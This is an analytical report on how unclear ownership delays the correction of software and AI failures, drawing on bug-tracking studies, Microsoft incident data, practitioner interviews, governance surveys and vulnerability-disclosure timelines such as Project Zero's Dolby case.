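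The effect of those hesitations depends on how often they recur. If a correction takes 60 days of work and a shared inbox adds three days before anyone responds, the total time grows by 5%. If the same delay occurs at five handovers, it adds 15 days, or 25%. An organisation also has managers, reminders and deadlines that a student alone in a room does not, and these could shorten each delay.

None of the people in these experiments was supervising an automated system. A nurse who expects software to raise the alarm may be slower to raise it than one who works without software. To test this, an experiment would have to vary whether the software was present, not just how many nurses were on duty.

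Researchers could test the effect of ownership more directly by randomly sending real failure reports to either a named engineer or a shared inbox, then comparing how long the errors take to fix.

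## Company records of incidents and bugs sent to the wrong team

Software companies keep records that can partly substitute for such a trial. Their tracking systems log who held each failure report, when it changed hands and when somebody closed it. The reports were not assigned at random, so differences in difficulty can confound any comparison between those that went straight to the right team and those that did not. But the delays occurred in actual work, and one set of logs separates the time each team spent on an incident.

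### Reports that change hands at Mozilla and Eclipse

*Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) analysed about 445,000 bug reports from the open-source projects Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Eclipse, which makes tools for programmers. Developers had reassigned, or "tossed", 37% of Mozilla's reports and 44% of Eclipse's at least once.

Those shares cover only 64,476 reports, about one in seven of the total. In each case someone took on the bug and fixed it, and another person verified the fix, so these reports count as corrections here. Many of the others were probably duplicates, mistakes or too vague to use, but some may have described real bugs that nobody fixed. If developers are more likely to abandon a report after several tosses, the sample leaves out the worst cases.

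Much of the delay came before anyone was assigned the bug, a plain case of diffuse responsibility. Among the verified bugs, Eclipse took an average of 5.2 days to act on a new report and another 19.3 days to assign it to a developer. For Mozilla, the averages were 7.1 and 38.1 days. Fixed Mozilla bugs therefore spent an average of about six weeks without an assigned developer.

Each toss then took roughly 30 to 60 days on average, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that tossing increases the time to correction. Their data do not quite establish this, because the first developer may have made a useful diagnosis between two tosses or may have done nothing. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some tosses are unavoidable, as when a bug affects several parts of the program or a developer leaves the project.

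Their counts allow a rough check of the routing model, which assumes that every assignment has the same chance of being right. At Mozilla, the first developer kept 63% of the reports, and the second kept 60% of those that moved on. At Eclipse, the figures were 56% and 63%. The second assignment seems to have been only slightly more likely to be right than the first, if at all.

### Why Windows engineers pass bugs on

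Guo and Zimmermann (2011), in *Not My Bug!*, asked Microsoft employees why a bug might change hands several times before someone fixed it. They surveyed people who had handled the most bugs in Windows Vista, an operating system with more than 40 million lines of code, and 358 replied. The answers fell into five groups, only some of which involve unclear ownership:

| Reason for passing a bug on | Typical case | Is ownership unclear? |
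|---|---|---|
| Finding the root cause | A button crashes because of a fault several layers below it | Not necessarily, since each layer may have an owner |
| Determining ownership | A fault lies between the USB team and the portable-devices team | Yes |
| Poor report | The report mentions a crash and little else | Not necessarily |
| Choosing a fix | Several teams could each fix the bug or work around it | Often, since each can leave it to the others |
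| Balancing workloads | A busy engineer hands the bug to a colleague | Usually not |

Finding the root cause was the most common reason. An engineer who doesn't know what is broken cannot tell whose job it is to fix it, even if every component has a named owner. A clearer list of owners would help little with these bugs, but it could settle many of the disputes in the second row.

In one bug's edit history, the search for an owner took about two days. An engineer assigned the bug to a colleague and asked whether it belonged to the colleague or to a third person. Within an hour, the colleague passed it to the third person, who returned it the next morning and denied owning it. After another day of investigation, the colleague sent it to a fourth engineer, who fixed it in two weeks. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so other disputes may have lasted much longer.

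Teams sometimes dispute who owns a bug because they lack an incentive to fix it. One respondent described teams that kept returning a bug to each other, a game known as "bug pong", to put off the work until someone more important demanded a fix. In a follow-up survey, most respondents called this kind of exchange uncommon. On average they judged 17.6% of all reassignments to be harmful, and the median answer was 10%. These estimates may be too low, since people may be lenient about a practice they take part in.

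Guo and Zimmermann also looked at whether passing a bug back to an earlier holder made a fix less likely. When two people exchanged a bug this way at the start of triage, its chance of being fixed was 11% above the baseline, compared with 4% below when the exchange came at the end. Respondents said that an early return often brings back missing information, such as the steps needed to reproduce the fault, while a late one tends to be an argument over whether to fix the bug at all. A report that returns to a team that had passed it on is a warning sign mainly late in triage.

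The number of reassignments is also a poor measure of neglect. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a bug would be reassigned more than five times were 3.7 times as high when engineers had raised its severity. People work harder to find the right owner for an urgent bug, while a minor one can sit in somebody's queue without ever being reassigned. These odds were 41% lower when the person who opened the bug and the first person to receive it had the same manager, and 23% lower when they worked in the same building. Guo and Zimmermann attribute this to easier conversation, although people may also know their own team's bugs better. Staff at a hospital and at its software vendor have different managers and work in different buildings.

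Vista bugs with more reassignments took longer to close, but Microsoft withheld the number of days. Guo and Zimmermann warn against trying to eliminate reassignment. Jeong and colleagues had built a tool to predict who would fix a bug, and in tests on past Mozilla reports it cut paths of nine reassignments to about 2.5. Sending a bug straight to its final fixer could leave out someone whose diagnosis made the fix possible.

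### Ten times slower, but for what reason?

*Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) uses a more detailed record, covering nine months of incidents that involved the physical networking team of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. For each incident, meaning an unplanned fault in a running service, Azure's logs listed every team that had handled it and how long each team had kept it. The networking team is responsible for every switch and router in the data centres and has the power to correct a failed switch, but other teams don't always know that a switch has failed.

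Of the incidents that passed through the networking team, 58% also went to another team before or after. An average of 1.6 teams investigated each incident that the networking team resolved, and in the worst case 11 did. On average, misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve as those sent directly to the responsible team.

Gao and colleagues caution that the misrouted incidents are probably a biased sample, because incidents that are hard to understand may be more likely to go to the wrong team. Another of their results supports this. Sending the incident directly to the networking team would have saved more than half the time in only 20% of cases. If misrouting alone made an incident take ten times as long, direct routing would have saved nine-tenths of the time. The typical misrouted incident therefore seems to have been slow for the right team as well, though a few very long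 incidents could still account for much of the tenfold average.

The logs also allow a better estimate, because researchers can ask how much sooner the same incident would have ended without its detours. This avoids comparing easy incidents with hard ones. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect of perfect routing on time to mitigation as follows:

| Severity of incident | Reduction in time to mitigation | Actual time as a multiple of time with perfect routing |
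|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 47.4% | 1.9 |
| High | 0.15% | 1.0 |

Misrouting made low- and medium-severity incidents last 1.5 to 2 times as long on average.

Even these figures may be too high. They appear to count all the time an incident spent with other teams as avoidable, but those teams sometimes did work that the networking team would otherwise have had to do. Customers often leave out important details when they report a problem, and the first teams to investigate add them. Those teams also narrow the search when they rule out a possible cause, such as a database fault.

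Better routing would save almost no time in high-severity incidents, because all the teams investigate at once instead of one after another. Investigating together takes considerable staff time. The 0.15% estimate doesn't show that shared responsibility is harmless in an emergency. It covers only time that better routing would recover, so it would exclude any time that teams in a joint investigation lose by waiting for one another to act.

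Azure's usual practice saves effort on any single incident but wastes a lot of effort in total. Gao and colleagues calculate that better routing across all teams could avoid an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day, and more than 302 hours on the worst tenth of days. Teams could spend those hours on other failures, so misrouting one incident may also delay the correction of another.

### What went wrong in 200 cases

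To find out why incidents are sent to the wrong team, Gao and colleagues examined 200 that had changed teams. In 122 of them, at least one team got involved unnecessarily because the failing system depended on that team's component. For example, if a customer cannot connect to a database, the database engineers may find that the database is healthy and suspect the network. Several kinds of network equipment and software connect the customer to the database, each with its own team, and any of these components could be causing the failure.

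In 28 cases, the fault lay with the customer, who had misconfigured something or overloaded a rented machine. More teams tend to get involved when none of them is responsible, because each has to rule itself out. When one customer could not open a shared folder, Azure's engineers checked the storage, the switches, the load balancer and the firewalls before they discovered that the customer's own firewall was blocking access. Similarly, if missing blood tests cause the failure in the invented hospital example, the vendor's engineers could spend weeks checking software that works as designed.

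Upgrades caused 52 of the 200 incidents, and some of these came from hardware suppliers with their own upgrade schedules. In 20 cases, one fault generated several reports and several teams investigated it in parallel without knowing that it was the same problem. (Some incidents belong to more than one of these groups.)

Most of these delays arose from uncertainty about the cause, but unclear ownership may also have contributed. The 27 network operators whom Gao and colleagues surveyed mentioned that it is hard to tell where one team's responsibilities end, especially in large organisations. Seventeen of them said that other people wrongly blamed the network for more than 60% of incidents. Network operators have a stake in that question, and the researchers acknowledge that the numbers are biased.

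### Software that chooses the team

When engineers can't tell which team should handle an incident, software might be able to. Gao and colleagues built a tool called a Scout, which predicts whether one particular team is responsible for an incident. The networking team's Scout finds the machines mentioned in the incident report and collects the last two hours of monitoring data about them. A machine learning model trained on past incidents then makes the prediction and gives a confidence score. When a report names no specific machine, the Scout leaves the decision to Azure's existing process.

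On past incidents, the Scout was correct for 97.5% of those it attributed to the networking team, compared with 87.2% for the existing process. It also identified 97.7% of the team's incidents, while the existing process identified 91.9%. Gao and colleagues report that the Scout reduced the time to mitigation for 65% of misrouted incidents in their data.

The researchers calculated that result by comparing the Scout's predictions with what engineers had done. They worked out how much time would have been saved if engineers had always followed the predictions. Azure has since used the Scout to make suggestions, which engineers are free to ignore. Some began to doubt it after it made mistakes on incidents whose cause they already knew. They also skipped the notes that explained when not to trust it, then complained about errors the notes had covered. The time actually saved therefore depends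 on how often engineers take its advice.

The deployment also showed that engineers sometimes helped with an incident without formally transferring it, so the system recorded the wrong team as having found the cause. Studies that rely on such logs will underestimate how often incidents move between teams because they miss these informal handovers.

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telecommunications equipment, went further and let software assign some bug reports without human approval. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) follows the introduction of a tool that predicts which team will resolve each new report by comparing it with past ones. The tool assigns the report itself if its confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise a human coordinator decides. It made its first unaided assignment in April 2019 and has since assigned about 30% of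 incoming reports, with 75% accuracy. Ericsson resolved those reports around 21% faster.

Removing the wait for a coordinator could explain part of the speedup, even though the tool is wrong a quarter of the time. This would fit the long delays before first assignment at Mozilla and Eclipse. But the tool handles only reports it can assign with high confidence. These are likely to resemble bugs that Ericsson has seen before, and familiar bugs may be quicker to fix no matter who assigns them. Borg and colleagues used a statistical method for estimating causal effects, which is better than comparing two averages, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Ericsson could settle the question by sending a random share of the high-confidence reports to human coordinators instead.

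Reactions to the tool at Ericsson were mixed. Teams working on higher-level parts of the products were more positive than those on lower-level parts. Ericsson staff also considered wrong assignments a more serious problem than users of a similar tool at a Turkish bank did. Borg and colleagues attributed the difficulty of introducing the tool to the size of the organisation and the complexity of its products.

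### A tenfold delay that comes from arithmetic

*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest comparison between services. It covers incidents in 20 large Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype, which together had more than 20,000 teams. The share of incidents that changed teams at least once ranged from 4.11% to 91.58% across the services. It was below about 10% in half of them and above 40% in five.

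They also report that reassignment increased triage time by an average of 10.16 times, where triage time runs from the first report until the incident reaches the correct team. This looks like independent support for the tenfold difference at Azure. But in each service, the multiple is almost exactly one divided by the reassignment rate. Five of the 20 services illustrate the pattern:

| Share of incidents reassigned | One divided by that share | Reported increase in triage time |
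|---|---|---|
| 91.58% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 51.50% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 18.77% | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 8.56% | 11.68 | 11.69 |
| 4.11% | 24.33 | 24.32 |

The other 15 match just as closely, and the small differences are what rounding would produce. A simple calculation explains why. Let r be the share of incidents that change teams and T the average time that those incidents spend in triage. Suppose that the researchers counted every other incident as having a triage time of zero. The average over all incidents is then r × T, and dividing the average for reassigned incidents by the average for all incidents gives:

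T / (r × T) = 1/r

The actual delay, T, cancels out, so it does not affect the multiple. For example, if 10 of a service's 100 incidents go to the wrong team first and each loses five minutes, the average loss over all 100 is half a minute, and a misrouted incident loses 10 times that average. If each loses five days, the average is half a day and the multiple is still 10.

Chen and colleagues do not print the formula they used, so this one is a reconstruction, but it fits their description. In discussing the study's limitations, they say they measured "the time spent on reassignments", which is zero for an incident that never changed teams, and concede that this measure may be biased. Monitoring software also filed about 91% of the reports automatically, so an incident could plausibly go to its first team with no recorded triage time. It is very unlikely that 20 services would all match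 the formula by chance.

The measure therefore ranks the services backwards. The service that misrouted nearly all its incidents appears least affected by misrouting, with a multiple of 1.09, while the one that misrouted the fewest appears most affected. The 10.16 is the average of the 20 multiples, so it contains no information about how long a reassignment takes. Gao and colleagues quote this tenfold figure in their introduction, but the problem doesn't affect their own figure, which they measured separately, using Azure's logs. The two numbers are similar by coincidence, which shouldn't count as a replication.

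On average, 41% of incidents at the second-highest severity level were reassigned to another team, compared with 15% at the lowest level. At the highest level only 1.4% were, perhaps because many teams join such incidents from the start, as they do at Azure. Because reassigned incidents have a different mix of severity levels from the rest, a study comparing the two groups needs to adjust for severity.

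Chen and colleagues also tested whether existing bug-assignment software could route the incidents. The most accurate program chose the right team on the first try for 71% of all incidents, but for only 52% of those that people had initially misrouted. This is direct evidence that misrouted incidents are harder to route, though they might be no harder to repair once they reach the right team.

### Slower mitigation in generative AI services

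None of these records separates machine learning systems from other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* does, using incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. The services it covers include Azure OpenAI, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents and compared them with the same number from other services. Microsoft does not disclose the actual times, so they appear in arbitrary units:

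| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Incidents mitigated with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |
| Average time to mitigation | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Mitigation took about 72% longer in the AI services. In their summary, the researchers link this to the large share of incidents that people report. They write that many of these incidents have to move between teams. If that were the main reason, misrouting would be a serious source of delay in AI systems in particular.

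Among the AI incidents, 14.3% of those that people detected were reassigned to another team, compared with about 9.3% of those that monitors detected. Together, these rates work out to about 11.2% of all AI incidents. The study gives no reassignment rate for the other services, where people detected a smaller share of incidents. If those services had the same two rates, about 10.0% of their incidents would have been reassigned, only 1.2 percentage points less than for the AI incidents.

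If every reassigned incident took ten times as long as a direct one, as at Azure, and the two groups of services were otherwise identical, the difference in reassignment rates would make the AI services about 6% slower, not 72%. With the average time for a direct incident set to 1, the AI services would average 1 + 9 × 0.112, or 2.01, and the others 1 + 9 × 0.100, or 1.90.

The other services may misroute fewer incidents than this assumes. But even if they misrouted none, each reassignment in the AI services would have to add about 4.2 units to account for the whole gap, nearly four times as long as the average AI incident takes from start to finish. Reassignment could explain some of the difference under such extreme assumptions, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

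AI incidents took longer within each type of detection, so human detection doesn't explain the gap either. They also took longer at every severity level, for every kind of mitigation, and whether or not engineers had a troubleshooting guide. A more likely explanation is that the systems were new and hard to diagnose. Nearly 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview. A wrong answer from a model could come from a faulty chip, a bad setting, a code bug or the way a customer used the model. Engineers also relied much less on quick improvised fixes than in other services, and needed code changes three times as often.

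Other kinds of diffuse responsibility could still slow error correction even if reassignment has little effect. If an incident stays with one team while its members wait for each other to act, it isn't recorded as a transfer.

Low-severity AI incidents took much longer to mitigate than more serious ones, because engineers often left an incident open when it did little harm. This fits the waiting game, in which delay grows as a failure does less harm each day. But a team with one conscientious owner and too much work would show the same pattern, so it isn't enough to distinguish diffuse responsibility from overwork.

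The times run only until mitigation, and correction may come much later. In a smaller sample of high-severity incidents, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% with a code change. More often they restored an earlier version, changed a setting or stopped the immediate harm some other way. Someone still had to repair the code afterwards, when the pressure was lower. The study also excluded incidents that were still open, so the longest delays may be missing.

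A newer study suggests that detection and containment can work well in AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs large language models for customers. Monitors detected about 74% of them, and about 96% affected a single endpoint, an address to which customers send requests. A fault confined to one endpoint should be easier to send to the right team, since fewer teams could be responsible. About 28% of the incidents required an urgent code fix. Engineers dealt with many of the others by redirecting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity. The detection rate was higher than in the earlier study, but this may reflect the choice of serious incidents as much as any improvement.

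Most of these incidents were also easy to recognise as failures. About 74% produced a standard server error, and time-outs were common. The invented hospital model would produce no such error when it missed a rural patient, because it would be running normally but giving a wrong score. The closest equivalent in the earlier study is the 14.5% of high-severity incidents in which a model returned an invalid answer. Users rather than monitors often noticed these. Someone who reports a poor answer can describe it, but usually can't tell whether the model, its settings or the hardware was at fault, and triage depends on that information.

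## What practitioners say about who owns model failures

Incident logs show which team held a report, but not whether the people who ignored it thought handling it was their job. They also come mainly from large companies that had already assigned most components to a team. Interviewers have asked people who build machine learning systems, many of them in smaller organisations, how they divide this work and whom they hold responsible for harm. Their answers help show where no one is responsible for a failure any longer, but not how long it then stays uncorrected.

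### Whom the researchers asked

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, only six of which were large technology companies. About half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning, and nine were software engineers. The interview guide covered who owned the data, what happened when its format changed, who tested the whole system, and whether an application had broken recently. The researchers then drew a map of each organisation's teams and added the problems interviewees had described.

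No two maps were quite alike. In 18 of the organisations, the team that built the model also ran it. In four others, the model team handed over code or files, and a product team had to make them work. The same fault could therefore belong to different teams in different companies. Nahar and colleagues found that large technology companies usually assigned responsibilities more clearly than small ones, and that some small companies decided who was responsible as they went along. If that is right, the records from Microsoft and Ericsson may understate how often a failure elsewhere has no owner.

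For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about harms their systems might cause. The engineers generally accepted that harm was possible but thought someone else, almost always outside their own team, should deal with it. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people who work on one part can ignore the details of the others. Some older studies found that modularity makes errors easier to repair, but it can also teach engineers to treat whatever happens outside their part as somebody else's concern.

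Slota, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy. They described the problem of many hands in AI systems, which different parties design, develop, deploy and regulate. Users who don't understand a system can't challenge it. Slota and colleagues conclude that accountability depends on building systems that people can question and adjust while using them. In the invented hospital example, such a system might let the hospital change how the software treats missing blood tests, so it would have both the power and a reason to correct the failure.

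### Four handovers

A failure can lose its owner when data, a model or knowledge passes from one party to another. The interviews contain examples from four such handovers:

| Handover | How a failure can lose its owner |
|---|---|
| Data supplier to model team | The supplier changes the data without telling the model team |
| Model team to product team | Each team checks its own part and nobody checks the whole |
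| Vendor to customer | The vendor considers its work finished, and the customer can't change the model |
| Departing employee to nobody | The person who understood the model leaves without passing that knowledge on |

Disagreements about training data were the most common complaint Nahar and colleagues heard. One interviewee worked on scam detection at a large technology company, using data that other teams collected and sometimes changed without warning. Each record could have thousands of fields, and the interviewee said, "I just cannot track 10,000 features." A data scientist working on food recommendations at a smaller company reported similar changes. Most of the organisations had no software to detect them, so a model could go on running after the meaning of its data had changed. The model team would probably get the blame for the resulting errors, but only the supplier would know what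 had changed. Some model teams could not work out which team to ask.

Other data problems had little to do with unclear ownership. A data scientist who forecast warehouse needs struggled to get data from the team in charge of the company's central database, because that team didn't want to spend time on a project whose effect on profits was hard to measure. Everyone knew whose job it was to provide the data, so naming an owner wouldn't have helped.

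In Nahar and colleagues' study, interviewees from five model teams said that their responsibility ended once they had delivered an accurate model, and they did not expect to test the finished product. In several organisations, the product team also had no plan to test it, or tested it only informally. The interviewees cited for these two findings come from different organisations, so it is unclear how often both teams in one organisation left the testing to each other. Some companies assigned the testing to an existing quality-assurance team with no experience of machine learning. That team was clearly responsible for testing but might not have recognised a model failure.

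The data scientist who worked on food recommendations also described a fault between two teams. The model team and the product team had made different assumptions about the inputs the model would receive, and they discovered this late in the project, after a lot of back and forth. Of the examples in these studies, this comes closest to a delay caused by divided responsibility, but the study does not report how long the delay lasted, and a single team might also have missed the mismatch.

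Once a system is in use, each of the two teams may have only part of the information needed to diagnose a failure. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, meaning automatic records of how a system behaves in use. The product or operations team usually controlled these records, and the model team couldn't always see them. Four interviewees said they relied on the product team to tell them about problems. Others complained that product teams knew too little about data science to give useful feedback.

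The vendor's handover to the customer adds a boundary between organisations. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study had built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source components, but did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. The engineer expected whoever used the demonstrations next to know about biased translations, and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side." Widder and Nafus thought the engineer was stating what seemed an obvious fact, not making an excuse. But a client who found a biased translation might have to trace it back through several organisations to find someone who could correct it.

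Another participant had worked closely with a customer to build a system at the customer's site, but could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype stage. Following up with every customer would have taken too much work as the business grew. If the system later failed, its builders might never have heard about it. One company offered its machine learning framework both as an open download and as a version that required an email address. A participant preferred the version that required an address because the company then knew who its customers were and could write to them. A vendor with its customers' addresses could also warn them about a fault.

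Orr and Davis (2020) heard similar views in Australia for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. They interviewed 21 people, seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. The interviewees placed responsibility on lawmakers, employers, clients, users and even the machines, while keeping a limited share for themselves. Clients had authority over a project but seldom understood the model, while the practitioners who did understand it worked within limits that others had set. One interviewee from a private company said that accountability did not come up in any discussion with clients, which would leave the two sides to settle who should correct a failure only after it had happened.

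*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a small interview study, found that developers ultimately left the main responsibility to users, however committed they were to preventing harm themselves. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, adds that organisations keep few records across the chain. This makes it hard to trace where a failure began or who has the power to fix it, and each party can plausibly blame another.

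Poor records can also leave a model without an owner when an employee leaves. Two people at a startup that used AI to give feedback on communication told Nahar and colleagues that the company had lost knowledge, and even a model, when people left because documentation was missing. A manager can reassign a departed employee's duties in a day, but the new owner may have to rebuild the model before correcting it. Interviewees at five other organisations said that their teams did not keep proper version histories of data or models. Without an earlier version to restore, a team can't roll back to limit the harm while it looks for the cause.

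### Reasons to doubt the explanations

People describing a failure at work have a reason to blame another team. Nahar and colleagues interviewed no dedicated data experts and no clients, and at several organisations they could speak to only one person. Their evidence about careless data suppliers therefore comes from the people who received the data. A supplier might reply that the model team never said it was using the data, or never said which fields mattered.

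The researchers sent a draft to their interviewees, and all ten who commented broadly agreed with it. This suggests that the researchers understood what people had told them, but the teams they did not interview had no chance to disagree.

The studies by Widder and Nafus and by Orr and Davis are limited in a different way, because the researchers asked about ethics in general. An engineer may feel no duty to prevent every misuse of a translation model, yet promptly fix a specific error that a customer reports. Some participants' stories suggest that companies do more than their engineers' views of responsibility would imply. One company cancelled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software. The participant who described this thought that owners act because a bad reputation reduces profits. Another participant's team removed tools that would have made it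 easier to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person.

The cancelled contract fits the waiting game, since bad publicity had made inaction damaging. It also suggests that what engineers say about responsibility may not reliably predict how quickly their employer responds under pressure. People may also not know why they hold back, as in the seizure experiment.

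### Named executives and shutdown plans

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, though with simpler questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, governance, security, privacy and new technology. It asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation:

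| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% |
| Chief information or technology officer | 18% |
| Chief information security officer | 13% |
| Don't know | 20% |

The one in five who did not know are the clearest sign of diffuse responsibility. But naming someone doesn't establish that a model has an owner, because the question is about who would answer for the harm, not who would correct the system. A board can order a correction, but it needs someone who knows how to make one. Researchers would learn more by picking one deployed model in each organisation, asking who would correct it, and then asking that person whether they could.

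ISACA also asked about one form of mitigation, halting an AI system after a security incident. More than half of respondents (56%) did not know how quickly their organisation could do this. Another 32% thought it would take up to an hour and 7% thought it would take longer, so about four in five of those who gave an estimate expected it to take an hour or less. In the full results, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

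A process may exist even if some staff don't know about it, since an auditor, for example, may never have needed to know what the operations staff would do. But a failure can take longer to fix if the person who discovers it doesn't know whom to call. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI governance, so it benefits from publicising such gaps.

Managers' answers can also sound more definite than they are. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes what managers, lawyers and executives told its author when asked who was responsible for AI risk. Some said they had a committee, and others said the IT department had approved the tool or that they trusted their staff to use it responsibly. The author points out that committees usually make recommendations rather than own a risk, and that IT departments mostly check security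 and compatibility. These are anecdotes, and the author used generative AI to prepare the column, but they show how an organisation could report having oversight when nobody is able to correct a wrong output.

A survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority provides better evidence that organisations name someone accountable. In 2024, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, according to a summary of the survey by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). An AI framework is a set of rules for the whole firm, so the figure doesn't show how many firms had an owner for each model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports the survey results, found that third parties accounted for a third of all uses of AI.

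The regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). This time, third-party AI accounted for 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). About 100 firms completed the questionnaire. Only 24% said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to Ifeng's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites the Financial Times. An executive at such a firm could be formally accountable for a model that nobody at the firm can diagnose. If the model failed, the executive could switch it off or press the supplier to fix it, but how long the fix took would depend largely on the supplier.

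## Vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and public audits

Academics and independent security researchers who discover a failure usually have no contract with anyone who could correct it, whereas a financial firm that can't correct its supplier's model can at least complain as a customer. The software industry has spent decades working out how such researchers should report security flaws, and it has kept dated records of how vendors responded. Most of these records concern ordinary software, but some separate the time a supplier took to act from the time its customers took.

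### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits before publishing it. The process usually has six steps:

1. The finder tells the vendor. If the flaw affects several vendors, the finder may go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and decides how serious it is.
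3. The vendor writes and tests a fix.
4. Companies that use the vendor's code in their own products add the fix to those products.
5. The finder or the vendor publishes the details, either on an agreed date or when a deadline runs out.
6. Users install the update.

The vendor clearly owns the second and third steps. The fourth falls to companies that did not write the faulty code and may not know about the flaw. The publication date puts pressure on the vendor and these companies, because attackers will also read the details. In the waiting game, publication raises d, the daily loss from leaving a failure open. Publication also exposes users to attack, and they can't fix the flaw themselves.

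*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated how publicly disclosing a flaw affects how soon the vendor patches it. The study modelled the daily chance that a vendor would patch a flaw it had not yet patched, which allowed the analysis to include flaws still unpatched when the study period ended. Once a flaw was public, that chance was nearly two and a half times as high. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance each day, this would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

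However, finders choose which flaws to publish, so public and private flaws may differ in other ways. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. In the raw data, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors patch those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concludes that private flaws took 35% longer to patch than public ones, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

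That conclusion appears to be backwards. The 35% comes from a multiplier of 1.35 on the daily chance of a patch, and a higher daily chance means a shorter wait. Severe flaws have a higher multiplier in the same model, which fits the post's view that vendors patch those first. In the printed model, the daily chance of a patch at average severity is 2.8 times as high for private flaws as for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure agrees with Arora and colleagues. Because the model fits the data poorly, it is weak evidence against them, but it can't count as support.

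### When the supplier has a fix and the customer does not

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Schoen (2022) analysed 376 flaws that the team reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and had not yet fixed the other 11. Fixes took 61 days on average, and the average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021.

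Few of these flaws remained open, so their unknown fix times should not distort the averages much. But Schoen warns that vendors may respond to Project Zero faster than to other finders because they know it will publish. The figures include no comparison group that faced no deadline, so they can't show how much time the deadline saved.

For three open-source browser projects, Schoen could also separate writing the fix from delivering it:

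| Browser or engine | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari | 11.6 | 61.1 |

Across all 75 browser flaws, about 80% of the time from report to release passed after the patch was public. Firefox holds back its security patches, so its time to a public patch includes some waiting. Each project has one main organisation behind it, so disputes between companies are an unlikely cause of the delays. Release schedules explain the pattern better. Apple ships WebKit fixes with updates to its whole operating system, while Chrome has its own frequent releases.

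Once a supplier has a fix, the companies that use its code still have to add the fix to their products. Willis (2025) calls this further delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the supplier's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. Companies that use the product then know to ask the supplier about a fix.

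A flaw in Dolby's audio decoder shows how long this can take. Many phone makers build the decoder into their Android phones. Dolby has to correct the code, but only the phone makers can deliver the correction. Google Project Zero (2026) reported the flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025 and later published these dates:

| Event | Date | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| First fix reaches ChromeOS, Google's laptop system | 18 September 2025 | 84 |
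| Google's Pixel phone team receives the fix | 8 October 2025 | 104 |
| Project Zero publishes the flaw | 15 October 2025 | 111 |
| Samsung becomes the first phone maker to ship the fix | 12 November 2025 | 139 |
| Pixel ships the fix | 5 January 2026 | 193 |

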